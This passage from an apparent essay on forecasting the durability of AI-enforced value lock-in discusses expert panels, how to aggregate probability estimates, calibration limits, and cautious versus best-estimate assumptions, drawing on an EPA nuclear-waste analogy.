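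Lock-in forecasters could borrow much from this exercise. Separate teams could first describe how an AI-enforced constitution might end, then estimate probabilities and publish their disagreements. Most current estimates come from one person or a few people who have discussed the subject with each other. A panel that included historians, computer security specialists and experts on failing organisations would probably think of ways for such a constitution to end that these forecasters have missed.

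Someone would still have to decide how to combine the teams' estimates. Suppose that four teams put the chance of a lock-in lasting 10,000 years at 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The ordinary average is 15%, and the 50% estimate accounts for about four-fifths of it. The geometric mean, which multiplies the four figures and takes the fourth root, is 2.7%. The choice between these two methods matters more than careful questioning of any one team.

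We also can't check whether experts are good at estimating how long locked-in values would last. The 3/n bound applies to experts as well as to machines. Showing with 95% confidence that events an expert calls "one in a thousand" happen no more often than that would take about 3,000 such forecasts, with none of the events happening. Experts can build a record on one-year forecasts, but skill at those may not carry over to forecasts for the next ten thousand years.

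### Cautious assumptions and best estimates

Regulators and forecasters also use assumptions about durability for different purposes. If the EPA assumes that guards will stay for a thousand years and they leave after a hundred, people may drill into the waste. Underestimating how long the guards will stay leads only to some unnecessary engineering, so it is sensible for the EPA to assume a shorter period than it expects. A forecaster who thought that the guards faced a constant hazard rate of 0.5% a year would give them a 61% chance of still being there after a century and an 8% chance after five centuries, whereas under its rule the EPA does not rely on them at all after the first century.

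The cautious assumption about how long locked-in values will last depends on what people fear. People who plan to rely on an AI-enforced ban on dangerous weapons should assume that it might fail early and ask what would protect them afterwards. For a locked-in tyranny, the cautious assumption is that it will last. The 100-year rule would be a poor guide there, because applying it would mean assuming that the tyranny ends after a century.
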